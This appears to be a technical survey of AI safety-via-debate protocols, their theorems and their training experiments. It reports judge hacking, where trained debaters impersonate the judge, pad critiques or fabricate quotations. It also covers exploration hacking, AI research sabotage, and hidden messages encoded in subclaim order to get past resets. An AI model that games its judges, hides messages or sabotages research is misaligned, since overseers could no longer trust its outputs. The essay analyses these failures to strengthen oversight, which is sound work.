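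Many arguments also fall between the two classes. If a plan succeeds only when ten uncertain things all go right, the argument for it is as fragile as a proof, but no program can verify its parts. Barnes and Christiano's physics arguments were often like this. An error in any one of many steps could undermine the whole argument, and the steps were everyday statements about things such as the forces on an iceberg. For such arguments, the proposal changes nothing unless Alice can find a different argument for the same conclusion.

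### A debate about sensitivity

For the same class of problems, Li and colleagues published a protocol in 2026 that makes an argument's fragility part of the debate. Alice commits to a yes or no for every subclaim, and Bob, who no longer estimates probabilities, examines how much her conclusion depends on each one.

In the model, human judgment is a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask it yes-or-no questions, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. Alice builds her argument during the debate, and all sides agree beforehand on the rule M_D for combining answers.

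The rule must be simple enough for people to verify that it gives the right result whenever the subclaims' answers are right. It may therefore exclude some valid splits of a claim because they are hard to verify, and a debater who proposes one of them loses. So a true claim with a stable argument can still fail because people cannot easily see that the subclaims establish it.

The debate proceeds as follows.

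1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If M_D does not turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob computes ρ at the answers she has given, using the second of the two linear programs for fractional block sensitivity. If it exceeds the agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights from that program. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
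5. After d levels, the judge answers the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Prover-estimator debate needs stability at the true answers, but here Bob measures it at the answers Alice gives. The two sets of answers are the same if Alice is honest, while a dishonest Alice has to invent evidence that looks robust, which takes many lies.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the limit on ρ is 4. Only 49 papers support it, but Alice says the claim is true. If she says 50 papers support it, she tells only one lie, but ρ is 50 because an error about any one of the 50 would reverse the result, so she loses at once. To stay within the limit, she has to claim at least 66 supporting papers. Bob then picks one of those at random. The table shows her options, assuming she tells as few lies as possible.

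| Papers Alice counts as supporting | ρ | Lies | Chance that Bob picks a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | none needed, Alice has lost |
| 66 | 3.9 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 2.6 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 2.0 | 50 | 51% |

For a majority vote, Bob only needs to choose at random among the papers on Alice's side. He does not need to know which papers she has lied about, or even whether she has lied.

Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgments but would fail if one of those judgments changed.

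The limit also affects an honest Alice. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, so it is true. If she reports them accurately, she loses immediately. She would do better to exaggerate and say that 66 support it. That takes 16 lies among the 66 papers she counts as supportive, and Bob would pick one 24% of the time. She could also give the wrong answer by saying that only 33 papers support the claim. That takes 17 lies among the 66 she counts as unsupportive, and Bob would pick one 26% of the time. If the judge settles whichever paper Bob picks, the right answer wins 76% of debates and the wrong one 74%. In such a close case, the protocol therefore gives Alice almost no reason to prefer the right answer, and some reason to misstate the evidence.

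### What the two protocols cost

An honest Alice has to make d splits and answer d · q subclaims to win under Li and colleagues' rules. With three levels of 99 papers each, she has to answer 297 subclaims, although the full argument has 970,299 smallest claims.

At a limit of 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one debate in 64. If the debaters repeat the debate 439 times on the same question, he catches it with a probability of at least 99.9%. The judge settles one claim in each debate, so the judge gives 439 answers. In general, for a question of n bits, about ρ^d · log n debates are enough to make the chance of missing a false answer very small.

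Prover-estimator debate could not use votes of 99, because Bob would have to give a probability for each of the 2^99 combinations of answers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can handle these votes because every paper on Alice's side has the same weight. For a less regular rule, his linear program may still have a constraint for nearly every combination of answers, so very wide splits can still be infeasible.

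The computation needed to handle a fragile argument also grows more slowly in Li and colleagues' protocol. In prover-estimator debate, the computation for a single debate grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), because it depends on 1/η² and η has to be smaller than the honest minimum. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, 1/η² alone is more than 65,000. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the computation for testing an answer, including the repeated debates, grows only like ρ^d.

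UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists how much compute the estimator needs among its open problems. It asks whether someone can remove one of the factors in the bound or prove that the bound is tight. Li and colleagues avoid the question by giving Bob a different task. The list also includes bringing back counterarguments, which the 2018 game had and prover-estimator debate does not. The only counterargument Li and colleagues' Bob can make is that a split is too sensitive.

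### Whether any protocol can do better

Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal* because their result about difficulty applies to each question separately, while many such results show only that some questions of a certain type need many queries. If every split in the argument for a particular answer has a ρ of at least some value, no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can reliably settle that question with far fewer than ρ^d queries. Their protocol needs about ρ^d debates for a good chance of catching a lie, so on that question it is as efficient as possible up to a constant factor.

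The earlier benchmark example has two levels of two-out-of-three votes. The new version of the program won all nine runs, so ρ is 3/2 at both levels and ρ² is 2.25.

1. Imagine a second world in which the claim is false because two runs failed on each of two benchmarks. There are 27 ways to choose these four runs, and each run belongs to 12 of them.
2. Pick one of the 27 ways at random. A checker who looks up a single run then finds a failure with probability 12/27, or 4/9, which is 1/ρ².
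3. A checker who looks up m runs finds a failure with probability at most 4m/9. If every lookup shows a success, the second world looks exactly like the first, and the checker has to treat them alike.
4. For the checker to be right at least 90% of the time in both worlds, 4m/9 must be at least 0.8, so m must be at least 2.

The true requirement in this case is slightly higher. The checker needs three lookups, because it finds a failure at most 74% of the time with two and 89% of the time with three.

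In the general proof, the second world also differs from the first in a set of answers that the checker seldom consults, and changing those answers reverses the conclusion. Such a set must exist because the first linear program for ρ gives a way to pick a reversing set at random so that each subclaim is included with probability at most 1/ρ. Li and colleagues apply this at the top split, then again inside each chosen subclaim, and the factors of 1/ρ multiply to 1/ρ^d.

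The checker is deliberately strong. It combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees the whole argument at once, can choose each question based on earlier answers, and can talk to Alice as much as it likes. The bound therefore counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it does not contradict the 2024 protocol. There, the judge settles only one step of an argument of any length, but Bob first has to predict the human answers to the other steps. For the record of 1,000 tests, the bound requires someone to look at 800 or more results, but an AI can do nearly all of this. Fragile arguments therefore mainly require more computation, and human time need not grow with their length.

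The assumption that all the smallest claims are different also matters. If a claim needed ten subclaims and the judge had to answer the same question for each, a single answer would settle the claim, even though ρ would be 10.

The upper and lower bounds meet only if the splits are about equally fragile. For example, the earlier claim that rests on five unanimous investigations with ten essential steps each has a lowest ρ of 5/3, and with that value the bound requires only 3 of the 50 steps. Li and colleagues also prove a version that uses the ρ of the whole argument, which is 5/3 × 10 ≈ 16.7. That version raises the requirement to 14 steps.

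The lower bound's most important assumption is that human answers could have been anything. In the benchmark example, the proof works because any four suitable runs might have failed. Real judgments follow patterns, and an AI that has learned them may know that some combinations never occur, or may see right away where any error must be. Bob in this theorem lacks such knowledge and can learn about a claim only by asking. The lower bound therefore does not rule out Barnes's proposal for a protocol that recognizes when debaters could find a flaw. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could avoid the lower bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

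So their theorem shows that the burden of fragility is unavoidable under the assumptions debate theory has used so far, but not for actual human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how much can depend on the structure of a black box's answers. They replace the two debaters with a single AI that has to convince a checker. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that this cannot work for all computations that consult a black box, because the result may depend on every answer.

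Chen and colleagues therefore look at two special cases. In one, the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers change. The checker then needs only about 1/ε queries against a cheating AI with limited computing power. Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a stricter condition than a low ρ. If a conclusion depends on one particular answer out of 1,000, changing that answer reverses it, so it is not robust. But its ρ is 1, because Bob can see from the rule which answer matters and always choose that one.

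In the other case, the answers fit a polynomial of low degree, like the extended table for 55. A single query is then enough, again against a cheating AI with limited computing power, however fragile the computation is. Chen and colleagues note that any database can take this form. Human judgment is harder to convert, because someone would have to supply values at points that do not correspond to any question a person could answer. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that methods that involve looking inside the black box will work for human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgment would be enough.

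## What the guarantee assumes about debaters and judges

Even when a true claim has a stable argument, Alice is guaranteed her minimum reward only if the judge is right about the smallest claims. A false claim goes unrewarded only if Bob can match Alice's ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build both conditions into their definitions, so it is easy to overlook how much they demand of real AI systems and people.

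### Bob has to know what Alice knows

In the soundness theorem, Bob can run Alice's strategy at every step of his own computation. He can test a set of probabilities against her strategy, see which subclaim she would pursue and whether she would call his estimate too high or too low, and correct the estimate before he commits to it. If Alice knows where her argument is flawed and acts on that knowledge, Bob can use her moves to find the flaw.

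Bob lacks this protection if he cannot consult Alice in this way. In the record of 1,000 tests, where ρ is 10 and the depth is 3, suppose one test failed and only Alice knows which. Bob thinks it 99% likely that all the tests passed. He divides the remaining 1% of doubt evenly among them as the debate descends, so he gives the failed test a 0.99999 probability of having passed. The rewards below are a new calculation.

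| Alice's answer | Opening | Judge's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All passed" (false), then she exposes the failed test | 0.000099 | 0.99999 | 1.000089 |
| "Not all passed" (true), then she exposes the failed test | 0.000001 | 0.99999 | 0.999991 |
| "All passed" (false), then she calls every estimate "about right" | 0.000099 | 0 | 0.000099 |

The false answer earns slightly more than the true one. In the first row, Alice gets the large reward for catching Bob's mistake, even though the judge has just confirmed that her original answer was wrong. The third row is more encouraging, because Alice loses nearly a full point by hiding the flaw. If she wants only reward, she will expose it, and Bob may learn to look for flaws of that kind.

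Alice and Bob are meant to have the same heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones. Irving explained this in the comments under his post with Brown-Cohen, after a reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. When Gurkenglas could not find the assumption stated anywhere, Irving agreed that they had failed to say it explicitly, having worked under it for years. Irving thinks Alice should not be able to hide things if the two models are similar and Bob can see either her thoughts or her context. This fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, so any such protocol needs some version of the rule "B knows what A knows".

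Debaters that start from the same model may not stay equally able, because training them for different roles can make their abilities diverge. Chen and colleagues list equal ability among the assumptions of debate that may be unrealistic, and this is one reason they do without a second AI. Li and colleagues' protocol keeps both debaters but avoids the problem, because Bob's chance of catching a lie does not depend on his knowledge of the subject.

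### The judge's answers count as the truth

In the formal model, a smallest claim is true if the judge says yes to it. The rule M_D then determines the truth of every larger claim, up to the original question. The "correct" answer is therefore the result of a full evaluation, which would split every claim into smallest claims and put each one to this judge. Debate aims to reach the same result with less work, so it cannot be more reliable than the full evaluation.

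Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the post, asked what happens if people always find claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. Steiner suspected that Bob could not defend himself even by predicting the judge, because a biased judge's answers need not be consistent with one another.

The theorem assumes that every claim has a single truth value. Suppose instead that Alice can argue about whether a treatment is worth offering in terms of how many patients survive, in which case the judges say yes, or how many die, in which case they say no. The facts are the same either way. If Bob's probability is 0.5 or less, Alice calls it too low and argues from survival. If it is above 0.5, she calls it too high and argues from deaths. When Bob then predicts the judges correctly, she gains at least half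 of that round's stakes. If he sticks to his earlier estimate, his error carries down to the judge's answer, where the stakes are higher. No probability protects him, because this claim has no single truth value for him to learn.

Irving replied that safety depends on whether the full evaluation and every slightly altered version of it are safe, and on whether debate training produces one of those versions. A systematic bias can make the first condition fail before debate is involved. Irving was particularly concerned about automated safety research, because many organizations plan to supervise it with methods like debate and people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

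### Occasional slips by the judge

Some of the judge's mistakes are random, so it would probably get the same question right on another day. In a full evaluation, these mistakes rarely change the outcome of a stable argument. If the judge errs 1% of the time, it gets the majority of nine unanimous votes wrong about once in 80 million times. In a fragile argument, random mistakes can make a wrong outcome almost certain. If 1,000 tests all passed, a full evaluation with the same judge has a 99.996% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one failed.

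The scoring is less forgiving than the evaluation, because the last round is worth ρ^(d+1) times the initial reward. What this does to the guarantee is again a new calculation. Suppose the judge is wrong about the final claim with probability e. In the completeness proof, Bob's loss in the last round then shrinks by up to e, and nothing else changes. Alice's guarantee becomes

Alice's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) − e.

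| Every split in the argument | Last round divided by initial reward | Minimum, perfect judge | Minimum, 1% errors | Error rate that removes the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5, all true, depth 3 | 7.7 | 0.1296 | 0.1196 | 13% |
| Majority of 9, all true, depth 6 | 61 | 0.0163 | 0.0063 | 1.6% |
| All of 10, depth 3 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | −0.0099 | 0.01% |

Bob can bring Alice down to these figures just by being certain of every true claim. She then gains nothing when the judge is right and loses a full point when the judge is wrong. Once the minimum is negative, she can do better by calling every estimate "about right", which never loses her anything. The equilibrium theorem then no longer follows, because it requires the honest strategy to have a positive minimum.

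Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If five people each err 2% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs about 0.008% of the time. That rate is just low enough for the test record in the last row, but each debate then needs five human answers.

### Mistakes that repeat

Asking more people does not help if they all make the same mistake. A systematic error also does much more damage than its frequency suggests, because the debaters influence which claim reaches the judge.

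Suppose the judge is always wrong about exactly one of the 531,441 smallest claims in the argument with six levels of unanimous votes of nine. Bob can give every true claim a probability of 1, except those on the branch leading to the misjudged claim, which he puts slightly lower. Alice's honest strategy is to pursue his largest error, so she follows that branch down, calls his estimate too low, and loses almost a full point when the judge wrongly rules the claim false.

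To avoid the trap, Alice has to know both what is true and what the judge will say, which are the same thing in the formal model. So both AIs have a reason to study the judge's mistakes. If they both predict the judge well, a stable argument can still lead to the right answer, because the judge would have to get at least 15,625 of the smallest claims, or about 3%, wrong to reverse the conclusion. The test record has no such margin, and one repeated mistake makes "not all passed" the answer that debate rewards. Even a 3% margin may give little protection against a bias that affects every claim of a certain kind.

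Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric can move human judges. They had language models debate four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns, and neither side could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

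- anchoring, the pull of whatever people hear first;
- a preference for longer answers;
- a preference for technical-sounding language;
- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68. The team recruited 400 people online, paid a bonus for naming the real culprit, and excluded 31 for failing a comprehension check or reading too fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate. On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

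The study's design probably favors the manipulation. The team kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy. But Bob couldn't point it out in prover-estimator debate either, since he only gives probabilities. If good phrasing made the judge 8.6 percentage points more likely to accept a final claim and Bob failed to allow for it, Alice would gain 0.086 on average, about five times the honest minimum for the votes of nine. This comparison is rough because the participants judged whole cases, not single small claims.

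Training can discover such phrasing without anyone designing it. Researchers call it judge hacking when training teaches an AI to win the judge's approval without being right. Arcadia Alignment, a group that runs debate experiments, worries that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that an AI trained directly on a language model's verdicts learned to fool that judge, and that adding an opponent reduced the problem. Instructions to the judge can also block tricks, but only those a developer has thought of. Brown-Cohen and Kenton told one judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that cited an advanced result without proving it, because Alice might cite results that do not exist.

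In prover-estimator debate, Alice profits from a phrase that fools the judge only until Bob learns to expect it and adjusts his probabilities. After that she gains nothing from it on average, but neither AI has any reason to correct the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a 2026 study using code and logic problems, recommends checking two things before using debate to label a new kind of data: whether the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says or just takes it on trust.

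### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for UK AISI, proposes a defense for when people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. It assumes only that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution. Bob may mark up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any he chooses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of errors within that limit.

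In the votes-of-nine example, setting ε at 1% lets Bob mark 5,314 of the smallest claims. He needs 15,625 to reverse the conclusion, so Alice wins. The argument from the record of 1,000 tests holds only if ε is below 0.1%, because a single changed answer defeats it. The rule therefore favors much the same arguments as ρ-stability, but it protects against the judge's mistakes rather than Bob's doubts.

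The share of questions that people answer wrongly depends on which questions are counted. If these are the questions people normally get, trained debaters might steer towards strange, rare ones, and people could be wrong about all of those while staying within ε. A commenter pointed out the opposite danger, using an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle's answer to every one of them, and Alice can win only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. Developers could instead count the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. They can observe those questions, but still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

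Bob also has to decide which answers to overrule before he knows where the debate will go. Otherwise, he could overrule the judge's answer to whichever question came up. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever a question reaches the judge, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject the judge's answer, and tests on sample questions check that Cliff does not reject too many. Cliff must therefore have thought through a great deal in advance. Building up the list of rejections during the debate would be easier, but different branches can lead to the same question, and Irving did not know how to keep the rejections consistent across branches.

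Someone also has to choose ε, although many of the questions have no known answers. One reply suggests having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample, to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Another option is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little. This bases ε on what keeps debate useful, so people's actual error rate may be higher.

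### The safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman AI that does AI research inside the company that built it. The AI works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the data center. The main danger in the sketch is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims.

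1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the AI is wrong on at most a small share of questions.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because debate training continues.
4. At that error rate, the AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about prover-estimator debate mainly support the second claim. They connect the answers in equilibrium to those of the full evaluation, which the sketch calls M. The developer still has to show that M's answers are true, even when small errors alter them slightly. UK AISI's post version of the sketch places the judge's systematic errors at this step. The judge would be a model that imitates people, so the people have to be right often enough and the model has to imitate them faithfully. Trial debates on mathematics could test the people against known answers, but the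 results might not carry over to subjects without known answers.

M can also be wrong even when each individual judgment is reasonable. Alice might switch the meaning of a term between subclaims, as human debaters did with "the iceberg" in 2019. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time cannot notice the switch. Cross-examination penalizes this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not.

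The first claim requires that neither debater has a much better strategy that training has failed to find, which is a stronger condition than scores no longer improving. The theorems do not guarantee that training will meet this condition, and in Guan and Hou's experiment it did not. Buhl and colleagues consider the main obstacle to be *exploration hacking*, in which an AI avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, the Alice who keeps quiet about the failed test gives up nearly a full point, and as a result Bob never learns about the flaw. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters are not passing up rewards like this, but they do not know how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward the trained debater should have been able to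 find.

Buhl and colleagues treat instability as a limit on usefulness, not safety, because the protocol "will simply return no answer" to an unstable question. This fits the soundness theorem, which does not require stability. But under the July 2026 rules Alice always answers yes or no, so someone has to decide when to discard her answer. Her payoff in a single debate is too noisy to base that decision on, and without stable arguments she may earn about the same for a right answer as for a wrong one. If the developer uses her answers to unstable questions anyway, the equilibrium theorem does not limit how many are wrong.

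The fourth claim is necessary because the theorems limit only average errors. For the most important outputs, the sketch also has a version of the AI debate the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

### Information hidden in correct arguments

Debaters might hide messages in their subclaims that are unrelated to the answer, even when their argument leads to the right one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this as an open problem for their protocol. They cite Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* (2025), on blocking malicious use of free parameters, the choices that a task leaves open.

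Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, worked out how such a message could get through the 2024 doubly-efficient protocol. In that protocol, Alice risks losing only if a probability she states for some step is off by more than a small tolerance. She can therefore shift every probability within that tolerance, up to signal one thing or down to signal another, without affecting her chance of winning. The information she conveys per step grows with the square of the shift and adds up over the steps.

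The channel carries little information. In the least sensitive case covered (K = 1), the tolerance is 1/600. If each step is otherwise a fair coin flip, shifts of that size carry about 0.000008 bits per step, so Alice would need roughly 125,000 steps to send one bit. Holland and colleagues propose looking for persistent deviations across many consecutive steps. This adds work for the judge's side and limits only this trick.

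Prover-estimator debate gives Alice much more room to hide messages. She can list nine subclaims in 362,880 different orders, and the order doesn't affect a majority vote or her reward. Her choice of order can therefore carry 18 bits per round, or about 110 bits over six rounds. Shuffling the subclaims before anyone reads them would close this channel, but she would still control their wording and how she splits each claim. In Buhl and colleagues' setting, the resets are supposed to prevent one run of the AI from coordinating with the next. Hidden messages could get around this if later runs can read earlier papers or debate transcripts.

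## Experiments on training debaters

Both theorems describe debaters who already play well, without showing that training will produce them. Guan and Hou ran what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate, and their debaters learned almost nothing. Other teams have trained debaters with more success, but in simpler games that leave out most of the scoring the theorems depend on.

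### What a test would have to measure

To check the honest minimum, an experimenter could have Alice follow the honest strategy on questions with known answers and train Bob against her until his score stops improving. Her average reward should stay at or above 1/ρ^(d+1). To check the ceiling, the experimenter could freeze an Alice who always answers wrongly and train a new Bob against her. Her average reward should fall to about zero. Both tests need a well-trained Bob, because a weak one would neither push the honest Alice's reward down toward the minimum nor keep the lying Alice's reward low.

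The experimenter would also need to measure how stable Alice's arguments are, which is easy once someone has labeled the subclaims. A split into five subclaims has only 32 combinations of answers, so the linear program for fractional block sensitivity is tiny. If the theory is right, training should lead Alice to prefer splits with a low ρ.

Obfuscation is harder to test, because both AIs have to be able to tell that there is a flaw while neither can find it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) supplies arguments with annotated errors, which let researchers check whether a debater has identified a genuine flaw or only persuaded the judge. But an annotated error may be easy to spot. Researchers can test this by showing a model an argument with nine subclaims and asking whether the conclusion is true and which subclaim is false. If the model nearly always gets the first question right but gets the second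 right only one time in nine, the flaw is obfuscated for that model. Researchers can generate an unlimited supply of such flaws from number theory, because an experimenter who multiplies two large primes knows which interval contains a factor and the debaters don't.

### A prover and an estimator that did not learn

Guan and Hou took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and later runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Two much more capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the place of the human judge.

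Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each question in a batch. Bob was updated once per iteration to move his probabilities towards the judge's labels. Alice was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. She was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a full run.

Bob's accuracy stayed near 0.6. His Brier score fluctuated throughout, but over a somewhat narrower range than when neither model was learning. Alice's average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and close to zero with the larger ones. In the 1-billion-parameter run, her KL divergence, which measures how far her behavior had moved from the original model's, barely changed. Guan and Hou concluded that a frozen Alice would probably have done about as well. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations and showed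 no clearer signs of learning.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and her next one had no direct connection to the first. Bob's estimates stayed near 0.5 at every level, even though he had the whole passage in his prompt. The untrained 1-billion-parameter Bob also had trouble with the format. A few of his Brier scores were exactly zero, which would normally mean perfect estimates, but in those debates he failed to give a valid probability.

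### Bad incentives or weak models

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimization. In their view, honesty may be the best strategy in equilibrium, but training by small adjustments to a network's weights does not reach that equilibrium. They say the problems reinforce one another. Incoherent subclaims make the judge's labels noisier, noisy labels keep Bob from learning good probabilities, and Alice then gets no clear signal about which of his errors she could exploit. They call these failures structural and say that scale does not explain them.

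The chain of causes is plausible, but its first steps have little to do with incentives. The Brier score rewarded Bob only for predicting the labels, so he was not really playing a game. If he could not learn to predict them, the more likely explanation is that the model was too weak for the passages or the labels were too noisy. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely contributors, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that scale was not the cause.

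The labels may have had a more basic fault. Guan and Hou write that the judge's verdict on the last claim "induces correctness labels for the path of subclaims" above it. If those claims inherited the verdict, many of the labels would be wrong, because a false claim can have true subclaims, a fact that obfuscated arguments rely on.

Their scoring also differed from the protocol's in ways that matter for the theory. They describe no stakes that grow from round to round, no reward for predicting how Bob's estimates will change, and no rule for computing a claim's truth from its subclaims, without which ρ is undefined for an argument. To reflect the stability requirement, they had the judge check each final claim several times and took the majority answer. This makes the judge more reliable but doesn't affect the stability of Alice's argument.

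Alice's reward is therefore hard to interpret. Guan and Hou read the theory as predicting a positive average reward for an honest prover and a negative one for a liar. But under the July 2026 theorem, a liar facing a suitable Bob earns at most slightly more than zero, and an honest prover may be guaranteed only 0.0001. Even with the protocol's own scoring, an average near zero could come from an honest Alice with fragile arguments, a liar whose reward Bob was keeping down, or two models playing almost at random.

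The debaters were also much weaker than their judge, whereas debate is meant for debaters who are stronger than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, without training any of the models. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, it made no measurable difference. One of those two pairs had a 35-billion-parameter debater and a 4-billion-parameter judge, so a larger model is not automatically a useful critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a Bob who is right about 60% of the time would do little to improve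 GPT-5 mini's verdicts.

The completeness theorem also does not apply to weak debaters, because an Alice who produces subclaims unrelated to the question is unlikely to meet the provability condition.

In the abstract, Guan and Hou say that their agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or carry no information. But in their results Alice hardly moved from where she started, so it is doubtful that she learned any strategy. The experiment also had no planted flaws and no measure of obfuscation, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that their setup failed even in non-adversarial settings. So the experiment gives no evidence on whether prover-estimator debate handles obfuscated arguments. It does show that small models cannot be relied on to produce coherent decompositions without further help.

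### What stronger models learn in simpler debates

The reading questions were probably not the obstacle. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used QuALITY, and training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. In these debates, each side defended an assigned answer, and neither side split claims into subclaims.

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported a much larger training run on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a short critique, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob, and the judge stayed fixed. They compared this debate training with training Alice on the judge's verdicts alone and with training her on the correct answers.

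| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but having Bob in the game also kept Alice's accuracy near its peak as training went on. This matters more, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

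Bob's behavior was less reassuring. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton then limited critiques to 150 words. They think that training critics will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before its verdict, Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which the solutions improved, but the critic learned to defeat correct ones with spurious objections.

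Prover-estimator debate would remove this temptation, since Bob gives only numbers and cannot pad or bluff. A side experiment suggests that his job might also be easier to learn. Brown-Cohen and Kenton froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An estimator needs something like the first skill and never has to persuade anyone. The result also counts against blaming Guan and Hou's failure on optimization in general, because a more capable model with reliable labels did learn to judge claims. Still, judging a complete solution to a mathematics problem may be easier than assigning probabilities to subclaims that Alice has chosen for their difficulty.

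### How often the estimator should learn

Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob more often than Alice, which assumes that it matters whether Bob adapts to Alice. Evidence for this from other forms of debate is mixed.

Arcadia Alignment studied debate without training, by generating many solutions and critiques and keeping those that did best with the judge. For each of 28 programming, logic and formal mathematics questions, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected solutions. Also selecting the critic's best critiques made almost no measurable difference. However, the method could not detect small effects, and picking the best of ten solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run.

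In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's early trials, frozen critics did no better than no critic, which led them to the opposite conclusion, that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The results may differ because a long training run gives Alice time to discover what a fixed critic misses, while choosing among solutions she could already write does not. Neither team compared different update ratios. Guan and Hou followed the advice, but their updates fitted Bob to the judge's labels, so their results don't show what happens when he adapts to win the debate.

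### Designing the next experiments

Brown-Cohen and Irving suspected that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for practical training. They instead listed four properties that experiments should try to preserve. Neither of the two reinforcement learning experiments has all four.

| Property | Guan and Hou | Brown-Cohen and Kenton |
|---|---|---|
| Alice splits claims and uses Bob's estimates to choose the next one | Yes | No, she writes one complete solution |
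| Alice earns rewards for predicting inconsistencies in Bob's estimates | None described | No |
| The judge's answer to the last claim decides whether Bob's estimate was right | Partly, with labels for earlier subclaims too | No, the judge rules on the original answer |
| Training aims for an equilibrium with Alice as leader | Five updates to Bob for each one to Alice | Roughly equal training for both |

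Brown-Cohen and colleagues also advise giving the debaters different roles. In many earlier experiments, the two debaters differed only in who spoke first. On an open-ended task, one side has to propose a solution, so it makes sense for the other to focus on finding flaws and judging the evidence.

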